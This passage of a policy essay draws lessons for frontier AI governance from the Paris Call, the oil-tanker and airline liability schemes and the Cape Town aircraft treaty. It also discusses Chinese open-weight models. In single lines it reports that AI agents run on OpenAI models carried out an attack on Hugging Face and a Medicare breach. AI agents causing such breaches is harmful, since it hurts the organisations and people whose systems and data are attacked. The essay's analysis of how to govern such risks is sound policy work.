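Verification between the two countries could therefore begin with released models, which can be tested without a treaty and with little trust. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested both Chinese and foreign models. If an American institute ran the same tests on the same models and published its results, each side would learn whether it could believe the other's results. This would not cover unreleased models, which is a serious gap because nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

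### The Chinese case for open models

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, not from technological barriers, TechCentral reports. The company released the weights of its latest model in line with that view. His argument is stronger than American officials tend to admit. A hospital in Kenya needs a capable model to find the flaws in its software before an attacker does, and it may not be able to afford an American one. Once the hospital has downloaded a model, no government can switch it off.

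But the attacker can download the same model, so Tang's argument depends on defenders using it first. A large bank with a security team could plausibly do that, but it is much less likely for the hospital, which may take months to install a fix. Broad access also does little against biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus.

Bessent claimed the opposite in November, telling CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents carried out both the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach. Closed models cause accidents too, although their developers can shut them down.

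Open models cannot be recalled once they are released, so a framework that covered China's would have to apply its main safety measures beforehand. For instance, a developer might strip out each model's safeguards, as a malicious user would, then test the model and keep the weights private if the stripped version crossed a threshold. The Chinese commitments already mention safety measures for open-source releases, so the drafters could build on that clause.

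### Starting without China or drafting with it

One way to deal with China is to finish the rules first and apply them to Chinese models when they enter the market, as Hassabis proposes. This is quick because the drafters don't need Beijing's agreement, and the EU's AI Act already works this way for anyone who sells in Europe. Regulators could enforce the rules against a cloud company that hosts a Chinese model or a bank that uses one. They could do little about someone who downloads the weights at home, or about the 28 countries that have signed up as China's partners. After years of chip restrictions, Beijing would probably also see an American entry test as another trade barrier.

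The alternative is to bring China in while the text is still a draft. China has signed international AI texts before, including the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain did not sign. Singer argues that an idea needs recognisably Chinese roots to have lasting legitimacy in China. A finished American text would lack those roots. Singer also notes that Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed at Bletchley.

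However, joint drafting would be slow, and each side might push for rules that mostly hampered the other. American companies also have reason to be nervous about contact with Chinese developers. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of AI, a founding member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial exchanges, but that its limits are unclear enough to discourage them. And the current US president does not want to share his country's lead in AI.

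It would probably be better to draft the text without China but in separate parts, so that China can adopt some of them under its own name. The incident scale and the test methods are the obvious parts to share, because the two governments have already agreed to warn each other and British and Chinese evaluators already use some of the same software. Each country could keep its own thresholds and penalties for now. Drafters could use the exchange on testing that Bessent promised to show CAICT the shared parts before finishing them. CAICT was already sending Chinese companies to read OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies in early 2025, so persuading it to read the draft should be easy.

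## Microsoft's campaign for cybersecurity rules and the 2018 Paris Call

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the world's governments for a treaty to protect civilians from cyberattacks by states. In November 2018, 51 governments endorsed the Paris Call, which grew partly out of his campaign but had no binding duties and no way to identify attackers. No earlier case is closer to what the AI companies are attempting, since a technology company proposed the rules, recruited other companies and then sought support from governments.

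### The Digital Geneva Convention

Smith made the proposal in his speech *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) at the RSA Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, but governments were now hacking civilians in peacetime. One of his examples was the 2014 attack on Sony, which he described as North Korea's retaliation for a film.

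That April Microsoft published three policy papers with the details. The paper on states, *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace*, has ten clauses. Governments would promise not to attack hospitals, power companies or the financial system, not to steal trade secrets to help other companies compete, and not to require backdoors (hidden means of access) in commercial products. They would normally report software flaws to the vendor instead of saving them for attacks, and they would limit the cyber weapons they built. Microsoft wanted a "legally binding framework", although it accepted that voluntary agreements might come first.

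Such a treaty would do little if attackers could deny responsibility. Microsoft had already said in *Cybersecurity norms for nation-states and the global ICT industry* (2016) that norms were "unlikely to be effective as a policy tool" unless attribution improved. In *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, it therefore proposed a non-governmental body of forensic experts. Technology companies would give the body data about an attack, its experts would work out who was responsible, other specialists would review the findings, and the body would publish them. Governments could contribute expertise but not veto a report. The body would investigate only the most serious attacks, such as those on water utilities or bank clearing systems, and would leave any punishment to governments.

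Even at its most ambitious, the plan relied on exposure and contained no sanctions of its own. Even that was probably more than many governments would accept, because a government that left attribution to outsiders would lose control over when to accuse a rival and might see its own operations revealed. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* notes that Microsoft anticipated in its 2016 proposal that governments might be reluctant to give an independent organisation this role.

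In the same week that the three papers appeared, the G7 countries issued a declaration that supported voluntary norms and left each state to make its own attributions. Smith (2017) welcomed the declaration but objected to both points. "The challenge with voluntary norms is that they are just that: 'voluntary,'" he wrote.

### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

Microsoft could make faster progress with other companies than with governments. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a law journal comment, judged the companies' own pledge to be perhaps the part of the plan most likely to succeed. The pledge would also answer two earlier complaints. According to War on the Rocks, some officials had asked in 2015 why Microsoft was writing norms for states and none for industry. When Microsoft added industry norms in 2016, critics asked why no other company had joined it.

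On 17 April 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all customers everywhere, oppose attacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, help users defend themselves, and work together on security (Microsoft, *34 companies stand up for cybersecurity with a tech accord*, 2018).

This was already weaker than the third of Microsoft's 2017 papers, *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace*. Under that draft, companies would refuse to help any government attack any customer anywhere. In the signed version, they refuse to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". In a chapter of *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), edited by Broeders and van den Berg, the political scientists Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez point out that this does not rule out helping one state attack another. The four principles also leave out the draft's promises to issue security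 patches to all users at the same time and not to trade in software flaws for offensive use.

The looser text probably helped recruitment. Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* counted 45 signatories by June 2018, including Facebook but not Apple, Amazon or Google. By July 2019 there were 110, none from China, Russia or Israel. Gorwa and Peez read statements published by 40 of these companies and found that they disagreed about what the accord was. Several described it as a way to fight cybercrime, and one compared it to NATO's mutual defence clause. The companies promised to report on their progress, but nobody else checked it. By contrast, members of the Global Network Initiative, an older alliance on privacy and censorship, undergo independent assessments every two years.

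Microsoft had meanwhile lowered its expectations of governments. In December 2017, eight months after Smith's complaint about voluntary norms, a Microsoft blog post called norms "a valid and timely option". By the launch of the accord, the company was describing the convention as a long-term goal.

### France takes over

President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) listed 370 signatories, including 51 governments, more than 200 companies and business associations, and almost 100 non-governmental organisations. The Council of Europe counted only 130 corporations and groups. Every EU member, Japan and South Korea signed. Google also signed, although it had not joined the Tech Accord.

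France issued the Paris Call, but Gorwa and Peez describe it as closely planned with Microsoft. DGA Group's *Developing and securing multilateral agreement on global cyber norms* says that the consultancy drafted non-binding norms for "a global technology company" and recruited governments and companies to support them, and that this work led to the Call. It doesn't name the client, but the description fits Microsoft. A consultancy does have good reason to exaggerate its role.

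The Call grew quickly for a year and then slowly. By November 2019 it had more than 1,000 signatories, including 74 states, according to Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019). By April 2025 the Call's website, *For trust and security in cyberspace*, listed 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 other organisations and 706 companies. Only seven more states, including the United States, had joined in more than five years.

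Most major cyber powers other than Britain did not sign the Paris Call. Axios' *U.S. hasn't signed cyber principles — yet* (2018) reported that the United States, Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Israel had all stayed out, probably because they did not want even non-binding limits on their operations. Axios also pointed to President Trump's preference for bilateral deals. The State Department told Inside Cybersecurity that it supported the Call's objectives but had "reservations with certain elements of the text itself".

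The United States joined three years later, in November 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced its support in Paris. *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (Price, 2021) linked the decision to the Biden administration's pledge to renew American engagement abroad. In *New US State Dept. Bureau opens door to next generation cyber diplomacy*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord companies had publicly urged the government to join, but the change of administration seems the more likely cause. Russia and China do not appear to have joined since.

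### From ten clauses to nine principles

A French government briefing called the text a "political declaration". The version the French Foreign Ministry published contains nine principles. The table compares them and the preamble with what Microsoft had asked for in April 2017.

| Microsoft's proposal | Nearest passage in the Paris Call | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| States do not attack critical infrastructure | Prevent and recover from attacks that harm it | Each state's duty to refrain |
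| States do not attack financial systems or cloud services | Prevent damage to the "public core" of the internet | Any mention of finance or the cloud |
| States do not hack journalists, or citizens involved in elections | Strengthen the capacity to prevent foreign interference in elections | Protection for personal accounts |
| States do not steal companies' intellectual property | Prevent such theft | Each state's duty to refrain |
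| States do not insert or require backdoors | Make digital products more secure | The ban |
| States have a clear policy of reporting software flaws to vendors | Encourage everyone to disclose flaws responsibly | The specific duty on states |
| States show restraint in developing cyber weapons | None | The whole clause |
| States do not distribute cyber weapons | Develop ways to prevent the spread of malicious tools | The ban |
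| States limit offensive operations to avoid mass damage | Condemn indiscriminate or systemic harm in peacetime | The limit on a state's own operations |
| States help companies respond to attacks and do not obstruct them | Assist one another; welcome support for victims | The protection for response teams |
| Independent experts name the attacker | None | The whole body |
| A legally binding treaty | Existing international law and voluntary UN norms | New legal duties |

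The Paris Call covered nearly all the subjects in Microsoft's proposed rules but made weaker commitments. Where Microsoft wrote "refrain", the signatories "affirm our willingness to work together" to prevent harmful acts. A government that hacked a foreign hospital would be acting against the spirit of the Call and the preamble's condemnation of such attacks, but it would not be breaking an explicit promise.

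The Paris Call's passage on intellectual property shows how far its drafters went to avoid direct duties. It repeats, almost word for word, a commitment that the G20 adopted in 2015 after a deal between the United States and China. But where the G20 version began "no country should conduct or support" theft of intellectual property, the Call says only that signatories will work together to prevent it. Its supporters therefore endorsed a weaker commitment than the one China, Russia and the United States had already accepted.

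Under one new principle, signatories will take steps to stop private firms and other non-state actors from "hacking-back", or breaking into an attacker's systems in retaliation. This restraint is sensible because a company may misidentify the attacker. But Microsoft had asked for limits on governments, and the Call's clearest limit on offensive operations applies only to non-state actors.

### The UN norms and what states did

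Governments had been discussing cybersecurity rules at the UN long before Microsoft began its campaign. As Broeders and van den Berg recount, Russia proposed a resolution in 1998, hoping for a treaty banning information weapons. Western states replied that existing international law was enough. A group of government experts began work in 2004 so that states could discuss the problem without negotiating a treaty. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 they recommended eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime.

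This history helps to explain why Microsoft's proposed treaty made no progress. The governments most willing to work with an American company had spent years resisting a new treaty, while Russia, which had wanted one, was wary of giving companies a role in governing the internet. The Paris Call fitted the Western position because it gave companies a role without creating a new treaty.

The UN experts failed to reach consensus in 2017. In November 2018, the month of the Paris Call, the General Assembly approved two competing groups, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. Both started work in 2019. The Call supported the UN norms and brought in companies and civil society, but it added few new expectations of states.

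By then, scholars had seen little sign that the norms restrained anyone. In December 2015, five months after the experts recommended their norms, hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid, and many observers wondered why no government called this a violation. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which governments attributed to Russia, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Broeders and van den Berg note that no state was willing to say the attack had broken international law. They quote the researcher Tim Maurer, who described the 2015 norms as "considered voluntary, defined vaguely, and internalized weakly".

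This evidence is about the UN norms, and most of it predates the Call. The Call's own effect is harder to judge, because nobody can observe the attacks that governments decide against. Gorwa and Peez cite critics who thought it lacked the main cyber powers, any means of enforcement and the ambition of Smith's original plan. *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, a report from the German Marshall Fund think tank, was more hopeful. It said the Call could help governments and others put existing norms into practice, but recommended concrete goals for each working group and more effort to reach Africa and Asia. By the test Microsoft set in 2016, the Call was unlikely to work because it did nothing about attribution.

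### May a company propose law for states?

Microsoft was unelected, so citizens could not vote it out as they sometimes can a government that consents to a bad treaty. It also stood to gain from its proposal, since fewer attacks and a ban on backdoors would have made its products cheaper to defend and easier to sell abroad.

Gorwa and Peez give another reason to doubt Microsoft's neutrality. In 2007 the company became the first partner in PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained users' data. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed this in 2013, and Gorwa and Peez read Microsoft's later campaign partly as an attempt to win back customers' trust and hold competitors to the same standards. They also object to Smith's comparison of technology companies to the Red Cross, which is a non-profit. But they doubt that publicity was the only motive for joining the Tech Accord,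 since several of its largest signatories, including Facebook and Cisco, never issued a statement about joining.

Microsoft answered that cyberspace is unlike land or sea because private companies own most of it. They build and run the data centres, cables and laptops that states attack, and their engineers are usually the first to respond. Normative Orders, the site of a German research centre, published a similar argument that companies had a claim, and perhaps even an obligation, to set norms because governments were deadlocked and companies knew more about the technology.

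These are good reasons to let a company draft a text and give evidence about what would work, but weaker reasons to let it decide what governments owe one another. Owning a target of cyberattacks does not give a company the right to make law about it. This objection applies less to frontier AI developers, because most of the rules they propose would govern their own conduct.

Macron's sponsorship answered much of the objection, because governments could now choose whether to endorse a text that another government had put forward. But companies still had influence. The Cipher Brief's *When Corporate Interests and International Cyber Agreements Collide* objects that businesses sponsored and managed parts of the process. The Russian security company Kaspersky, for instance, co-chaired a working group even though Russia had not endorsed the Call. Yet the same essay, which also appears on Schneier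 on Security, calls the UN's telecommunications agency "moribund and ponderous" because governments run it with little outside involvement. Shared drafting is defensible if governments and the public know who wrote which clause and who paid for the work, but DGA Group still does not name its client.

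## Liability agreements by tanker owners and airlines that treaties replaced

Unlike Microsoft, which wanted governments to accept new duties, tanker owners in 1969 and airlines in 1995 accepted expensive duties themselves. They promised to compensate the people they harmed on better terms than the law required. Governments later wrote similar terms into treaties, which also bind companies that never joined the private schemes. Both groups acted partly because governments had threatened them with something worse.

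### The wreck of the Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. The oil fouled the coasts of south-west England and northern France. *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil Pollution in the Marine Environment* (International Group of P&I Clubs, IOPC Funds and ITOPF, 2021) puts the British government's costs at more than £3 million and the French government's at 38.3 million francs. Each government settled years later for about £1.5 million.

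They were lucky to get even that, because they needed to prove negligence and the ship belonged to a Bermudian company with no assets in either country. *“Torrey Canyon”, 45 Years On*, by Patrick Griggs, a lawyer whose firm advised the ship's liability insurers, explains that most tankers belonged to companies that owned a single ship, so after a wreck there was nothing left to seize. The Torrey Canyon's owners had two more tankers, and the British government arrested one in Singapore four months after the wreck. The owners also asked a US court to limit their liability to the value of what remained of the ship, a lifeboat worth $50.

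Britain asked the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), to change the law. In May 1967 the agency listed 21 proposals for study, including compulsory insurance and liability without proof of negligence. So governments were considering the main ideas of the later treaties before the industry published its own scheme.

### What the tanker owners promised

Seven oil companies, including BP, Shell and Esso, were the first to sign the *Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability For Oil Pollution* (1969), or TOVALOP. They published it in January 1969, and it took effect that October.

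Griggs thinks the companies began discussing a voluntary scheme before the wreck. Several tankers had spilled oil on the route around the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-1960s, and the industry feared that South Africa would demand proof of insurance and that other coastal states would follow. In May 1968, over breakfast in Cape Town, Griggs heard senior lawyers from BP's and Shell's tanker businesses discuss a voluntary scheme that might persuade these countries not to pass their own laws. That was a year after the wreck, so his belief that the talks began earlier rests on his impression of the conversation. Still, what he heard is good evidence that the companies wanted to prevent national laws.

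The first version was narrow. The *Rules* of the International Tanker Indemnity Association, the Bermudian insurer that covered TOVALOP members, set out its terms. If a member's tanker spilled oil that threatened a coast, the owner had to remove the oil or repay the national government's reasonable removal costs, unless the owner could prove that the tanker was not at fault. The limit was $100 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size), up to $10 million. Fishermen and hotel owners could not claim under this version and had to rely on ordinary law.

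In 1971, oil companies added a second scheme, a contract called CRISTAL, which created a fund to top up compensation when a spill cost more than the tanker owner had to pay. Each member contributed in proportion to the crude and fuel oil it received. According to Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP*, in June 1978 both schemes adopted terms close to those of the new treaties.

### A claim in figures

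The 1994 text of Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* shows how the two layers fitted together. Its amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.46 each in 1996.

Suppose a tanker of 50,000 gross tons spilled a CRISTAL member's oil off a country that had joined neither treaty, and the valid claims came to 40 million SDR, or about $58 million. The owner's share was 3 million SDR plus 420 SDR for each ton above 5,000:

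3,000,000 + (420 × 45,000) = 21.9 million SDR

The owner, or in practice its insurer, paid this first. CRISTAL then paid the remaining 18.1 million. The ceiling for both layers together was 32 million SDR plus 652 SDR for each ton above 5,000:

32,000,000 + (652 × 45,000) = 61.34 million SDR

If the claims had come to 80 million SDR, the victims would have received about 77% of their losses.

A claimant had to notify CRISTAL within two years and take reasonable steps to recover the money from other sources. CRISTAL was "the sole judge" of whether a claim was valid. Its contract created obligations only between CRISTAL and its member companies, so a fisherman had no right under the contract to challenge a rejection.

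A spill off Mozambique in April 1992 suggests how hard it could be for a country outside the treaties to claim compensation. The government claimed $10.7 million from the owner of the tanker Katina P and received $4.5 million, according to Cedre's *Katina P*. Cedre, a French organisation that studies spills, attributes the shortfall to Mozambique's lack of expertise and contingency plans as well as its absence from the treaties. It does not say whether the money came through TOVALOP. Four specialists from ITOPF, the tanker owners' federation that ran TOVALOP, went to Mozambique to advise the local authorities. But ITOPF also helped the shipowner's insurer review the claims, according to its *KATINA P, off Mozambique, 1992*. Mozambique might have done better with an adviser of its own.

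### How the private schemes filled the gap

In November 1969 governments concluded the Civil Liability Convention, which makes a tanker's owner liable for oil spills even if the owner was not at fault, with a few exceptions such as war. The Fund Convention followed in December 1971 and created an intergovernmental fund financed by companies that receive oil. Neither treaty could take effect until enough countries had ratified it. The same was true of the 1992 revisions, which raised the limits on compensation.

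| Who pays | Private terms in effect | Treaty concluded | Treaty in force | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker owners | TOVALOP, October 1969 | November 1969 | June 1975 | Nearly 6 years |
| Oil companies | CRISTAL, 1971 | December 1971 | October 1978 | About 7 years |
| Both, with higher limits | By February 1994 | November 1992 | May 1996 | Over 2 years |

The last row shows the closest match between a private text and a treaty. The 1992 version of the Civil Liability Convention sets the owner's limit at 3 million SDR plus 420 SDR for each ton above 5,000, the same formula as in CRISTAL's 1994 contract. Companies applied the treaty's figures more than two years before any court could.

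The schemes also covered countries that had not ratified the treaties. By 1977 the Civil Liability Convention had displaced TOVALOP in 32 countries, while TOVALOP's members owned 98% of the "Free World" tanker fleet, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977). A tanker spill off almost any other coast was therefore likely to involve an owner who had promised to pay.

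Unlike the companies' agreements, the treaties gave victims a legal right to compensation even from an owner that had not joined any agreement. IPIECA/ITOPF's *Oil Spill Compensation* (2007) explains that under the 1992 rules, larger tankers must carry proof of insurance and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

Governments also had a good reason to join. The Fund bills companies and other bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, so a small island state that imports little oil gets protection at almost no cost. None of the AI declarations offers a poor country anything as valuable for so little. The international system worked without the United States, which stayed out of the treaties and passed its own Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska.

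### Why the tanker schemes ended in 1997

As more countries ratified the treaties, the private schemes applied in fewer countries. On 6 November 1996, just over five months after the revised treaties came into force, ITOPF's members voted to end TOVALOP, according to *TOVALOP/ITOPF/CRISTAL (November 1996)*, a circular from the Norwegian insurer Gard. CRISTAL's board had already decided not to renew that scheme after its three-year term. Both schemes ended on 20 February 1997.

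By then, only 97 of IMO's 155 members had adopted the Civil Liability Convention (Knott 1997, *Hole appears in tanker spill cover*). The insurance broker Sedgwick warned that if a tanker sank off the coast of a country that hadn't, its owner could now "walk away" and leave the government to sue a company with no assets. The same thing had nearly happened to Britain in 1967.

After treaties replaced the earlier voluntary agreements, the main shipowners' insurers introduced two new ones in 2006. They raised the amount that owners of small tankers pay and made owners share the cost of a third, optional layer of compensation that governments had added in 2003. Changing the treaties would probably have taken much longer.

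### The airlines and the Warsaw limits

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight to 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300. A family could get more only by proving wilful misconduct by the airline. Governments agreed in 1955 to double the limit, but the United States thought the new limit was still far too low.

In 1965 the US government gave notice that it would leave the convention. It withdrew the notice the next year, after airlines serving the United States agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger regardless of negligence, according to the State Department's report in the U.S. Senate's *Convention for International Carriage by Air* (2000). The airlines could do this because the convention let airlines and passengers agree on a higher limit by contract. Airlines then had to join the agreement to fly to the United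 States.

The $75,000 limit then stayed the same for three decades. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have risen to over $300,000. Governments negotiated new limits in 1971 and 1975, but the US Senate did not approve them, largely because many senators opposed any limit. By the 1990s Japan had arranged unlimited compensation on its own, and other countries were threatening to abandon the common rules. O'Toole reported in Flight International that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, admitted the convention was in danger of collapse.

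### The antitrust permission of 1995

The airlines wanted antitrust immunity before discussing new liability terms, much as Dario Amodei wants a waiver for AI companies to discuss safety. IATA applied in September 1993, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order on Discussion Authority Regarding Limits and Conditions of Passenger Liability* (1995) granted the request in February 1995, with strict conditions. The talks could last 120 days and had to take place near Washington. All interested airlines had to receive notice, and officials from the Transportation and Justice departments could attend. IATA had to report on each meeting within 14 days. The airlines could not discuss fares or capacity, except for the cost of the compensation. They also needed the Transportation Department's approval before putting any agreement into effect.

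This is a useful model for the AI waiver because it let competitors talk without letting them decide alone. But the department was using a power over airlines that Congress had given it. No regulator has an equivalent power over AI developers, so Congress would probably have to create one.

In the order, the US government also said it expected airlines to accept liability without proof of fault and to set no limit on compensation for tickets sold in the United States. At first the airlines favoured a limit of 250,000 SDR, about $365,000. The US government signalled that it would oppose any limit on its citizens' rights, according to O'Toole, and the airlines gave way. Twelve of them signed IATA's *Intercarrier Agreement on Passenger Liability* on 31 October 1995, promising to waive the Warsaw limit entirely. Under a second IATA agreement, airlines gave up the right to contest the first 100,000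 SDR of each claim by arguing that they had taken all necessary precautions.

The airlines signed partly to avoid the long, expensive trials over wilful misconduct that followed disasters such as the Lockerbie bombing, according to Barry's *Unlimited liability*. African airlines worried about large claims from American and Japanese passengers, and IATA promised to help them buy insurance jointly.

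The department approved the agreements in February 1997, after dropping conditions that the airlines had opposed. Business Insurance's *US clears way for IATA agreement* (1997) reported this for one of the agreements. By June 2000, 122 airlines that together had more than 90% of the world's air transport business had signed the first agreement.

### What passed into the Montreal Convention

Governments concluded the Montreal Convention on 28 May 1999, and 52 countries signed it immediately. It came into force in November 2003, nearly seven years after the US government approved the private agreements. IATA's *A Universal Liability Regime for International Carriage by Air* counts 132 parties to the convention.

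| Term | Airlines' agreements | Montreal Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on compensation for death or injury | None | None |
| Liability without proof of fault | First 100,000 SDR, for airlines that signed the second agreement | First 100,000 SDR, for every airline the treaty covers |
| Place to sue | As under Warsaw | Also the passenger's home country, if the airline does business there |
| Adjustment for inflation | None | Review every five years |
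| Leaving | Any airline, with 12 months' notice | Only a government can leave |

The airlines had settled the main terms, and governments added the protections passengers needed for those terms to last. The need for an inflation review was clear from the $75,000 limit.

### Did the private agreements speed up the treaties?

The airlines' 1995 agreement to waive limits on their liability to passengers probably made it easier for governments to agree on treaties. In 1998 the US Senate approved a treaty on air cargo that also bound the United States to the 1955 passenger limits it had rejected for decades. The State Department explained that those limits were no longer an obstacle because most major airlines had waived them. Governments negotiated the Montreal Convention in two years, starting in 1997, after the United States had tried for more than four decades to raise or remove the limits.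 The negotiators also knew that most large airlines could operate under unlimited liability, because they had already accepted it.

The airlines' 1966 agreement seems to have delayed a new treaty. It offered enough to keep the United States in the Warsaw system, which removed the threat of a US withdrawal that might have forced governments to agree on a new treaty. The Senate's objections to any limit on liability also contributed to the delay.

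The tanker evidence is more mixed. Griggs reports that delegates to the 1969 treaty conference had the TOVALOP text as well as two draft treaties, so the scheme may have helped them negotiate. When a member's cargo spilled, CRISTAL also repaid its members for their contributions to the intergovernmental fund. This spread the cost among oil companies worldwide and may have made those in ratifying countries less likely to object.

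However, Sedgwick said in 1997 that many interested parties hoped the end of the schemes would force the remaining countries to ratify, evidently because they thought free private cover had let those countries wait. Membership figures don't settle whether it had. The IOPC Fund had 14 member states in October 1978 (*1993 Annual Report*) and 67 at the end of 1995 (*1995 Annual Report*), a gain of 53 in 17 years. Its 1992 successor had 120 members by November 2021, another 53 in 26 years. Ratification did not speed up over the long run after the private cover ended, but there were also fewer coastal countries left to join.

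### The conditions that helped

Tanker owners and airlines caused harm that could be measured in money. A government could bill a tanker owner for cleaning a beach, and courts already knew how to calculate a family's losses after a crash. Some AI incidents are similar. Australia, for example, could add up the cost of investigating and repairing the Medicare breach. It is much harder to assign a dollar amount when a model nearly helps someone make a weapon, or when the chance of a catastrophe rises slightly.

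Insurers made the promises credible, because a bankrupt shipowner could not keep its promise. They also enforced rules. For example, TOVALOP's insurer could refuse to repay a member's clean-up costs if the member had not reported the spill within 72 hours. An insurer of AI developers could set the same condition, which would have given OpenAI a financial reason to report the Medicare breach promptly, at least to its insurer.

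Because nearly every company joined, careful companies did not lose business to cheaper rivals that had made no commitments. TOVALOP covered 97% of the world's tanker tonnage by the time it ended. A frontier AI scheme would need far fewer members to reach that coverage, but some would have to be Chinese.

Planning for the agreements to end also mattered. CRISTAL was originally titled an "interim" supplement, and it later ran for three-year terms, so members regularly had to decide whether they still needed it. The Transportation Department likewise approved the airline talks as a way to reach an interim solution until a treaty came into force. The 1966 agreement had no end date, and its liability limit lasted far too long.

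AI developers could copy these compensation schemes more easily than they could agree on capability thresholds. Anyone could check whether TOVALOP was working by seeing whether owners paid after a spill. Nobody had to inspect a rival's tanker, because TOVALOP had no rules on how owners built or steered their ships.

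## The aircraft finance treaty that manufacturers helped to write

In the 1990s, aircraft manufacturers and the banks and leasing companies that financed aircraft wanted help collecting what airlines owed them. They got it in the Cape Town Convention of 2001, which helps a lender or lessor recover an aircraft from an airline that has stopped paying, even when the aircraft is abroad. Industry groups helped write the first draft of the convention's aircraft rules, and 87 states have since accepted the rules.

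### Why an aircraft is hard to repossess

Most airlines borrow money to buy their aircraft, using the aircraft as security, or rent them from leasing companies. About 58% of commercial aircraft worldwide and 80% of those in India are on lease, according to figures from IATA, the airlines' trade body, cited in Mondaq's *India’s Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Rules, 2026*. For both lenders and leasing companies, the main protection is the right to take the aircraft back.

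Suppose an Irish company leases a jet to an Indonesian airline, which stops paying while the jet is in Nigeria. The lease may be valid in Ireland, but a Nigerian court might rank the claims on the jet differently, and an Indonesian bankruptcy court might freeze all of the airline's property for years. The lessor also cannot place the jet with an airline in another country until the country where it is registered removes it from its register, because no aircraft can be on two registers at once. Financiers charged for these risks, so a well-run airline in a country with slow courts paid more for credit than its own finances justified.

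### How the manufacturers joined the drafting

The Canadian government began the project in 1988 by proposing it to the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT), an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts treaties on commercial law. According to the Cape Town Convention Academic Project's *Documentary History of the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2020), a Canadian law professor then studied the problem, UNIDROIT sent businesses a questionnaire, and a study group under the Oxford professor Roy Goode started drafting a text in 1993.

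In 1994 UNIDROIT asked Airbus and Boeing to form an industry group to advise it, according to the Aviation Working Group's *History of AWG*. The two rivals agreed and invited other manufacturers, banks and leasing companies to join. Their group, the AWG, insisted that the treaty reflect "asset-based financing and leasing principles", which means that a financier should be able to rely on the aircraft itself and not only on the airline's finances.

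AWG sent UNIDROIT a memorandum in 1995 and a second one in March 1996 that included a draft text for aircraft. The study group read that draft alongside its own articles the following month. In 1997 UNIDROIT's president let an outside group draft the aircraft rules. Jeffrey Wool, the study group's consultant on aviation finance, organised the group. Its core members were two industry bodies, AWG and IATA, and the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

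Governments then spent almost three years on the text. Their experts met three times between February 1999 and March 2000, with separate working groups on insolvency and public international law, and ICAO's legal committee reviewed the result. A diplomatic conference in Cape Town adopted the convention and its aircraft protocol on 16 November 2001. Companies had no vote there, and each state decided for itself whether to join. But the industry's main idea stayed in the text. The convention's preamble says that its rules must "reflect the principles underlying asset-based financing and leasing", which is almost word for word what AWG had wanted.

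Airbus and Boeing joined a project that an intergovernmental body had already been running for six years, so they didn't have to justify starting one. Microsoft, by contrast, had to find a government to sponsor its cybersecurity rules. Aircraft finance was also a narrower subject than cybersecurity, and the manufacturers understood it better than most of the officials did.

### A general treaty with optional parts

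The convention contains general rules on security interests and leasing for expensive equipment that moves between countries. It applies to a type of equipment only once a protocol for that type is in force. This let the aircraft rules go ahead without waiting for other industries. The protocol for trains, adopted in 2007, took effect only in 2024, and the one for satellites and other space equipment is still not in force.

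Some of the industry's demands were hard to reconcile with certain legal systems. UNIDROIT's *Declarations Deposited Under the Protocol to the Cape Town Convention* gives the example of repossession without a court order. The drafters therefore made the most contentious terms optional. Each state that joins the treaty declares which of these terms it accepts.

The most important choice concerns bankruptcy. Under a provision called Alternative A, whoever is running the insolvent airline has a fixed waiting period to remedy the airline's defaults and agree to meet its future obligations under the contract. Otherwise the creditor gets the aircraft. Another option lets an airline sign an irrevocable authorisation for its creditor to have the aircraft deregistered and exported.

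The treaty also set up an international electronic registry, which ICAO supervises. A bank in Tokyo can look up an engine or an airframe and see who has already registered a claim on it. A registered claim generally ranks ahead of later claims and unregistered ones.

The protocol entered into force on 1 March 2006, after eight states had ratified it. By 17 April 2026 it had 87 parties, according to UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Cape Town Convention and the Aircraft Protocol* (2026). The convention had 90, but Seychelles, Syria and Zimbabwe had joined no protocol, so the general rules had no equipment to cover in their case. Only 28 states signed the protocol, according to ICAO, so at least 59 of its parties joined later by accession. The optional terms probably made it easier for these states to accept a text they had not signed.

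### What the discount is worth

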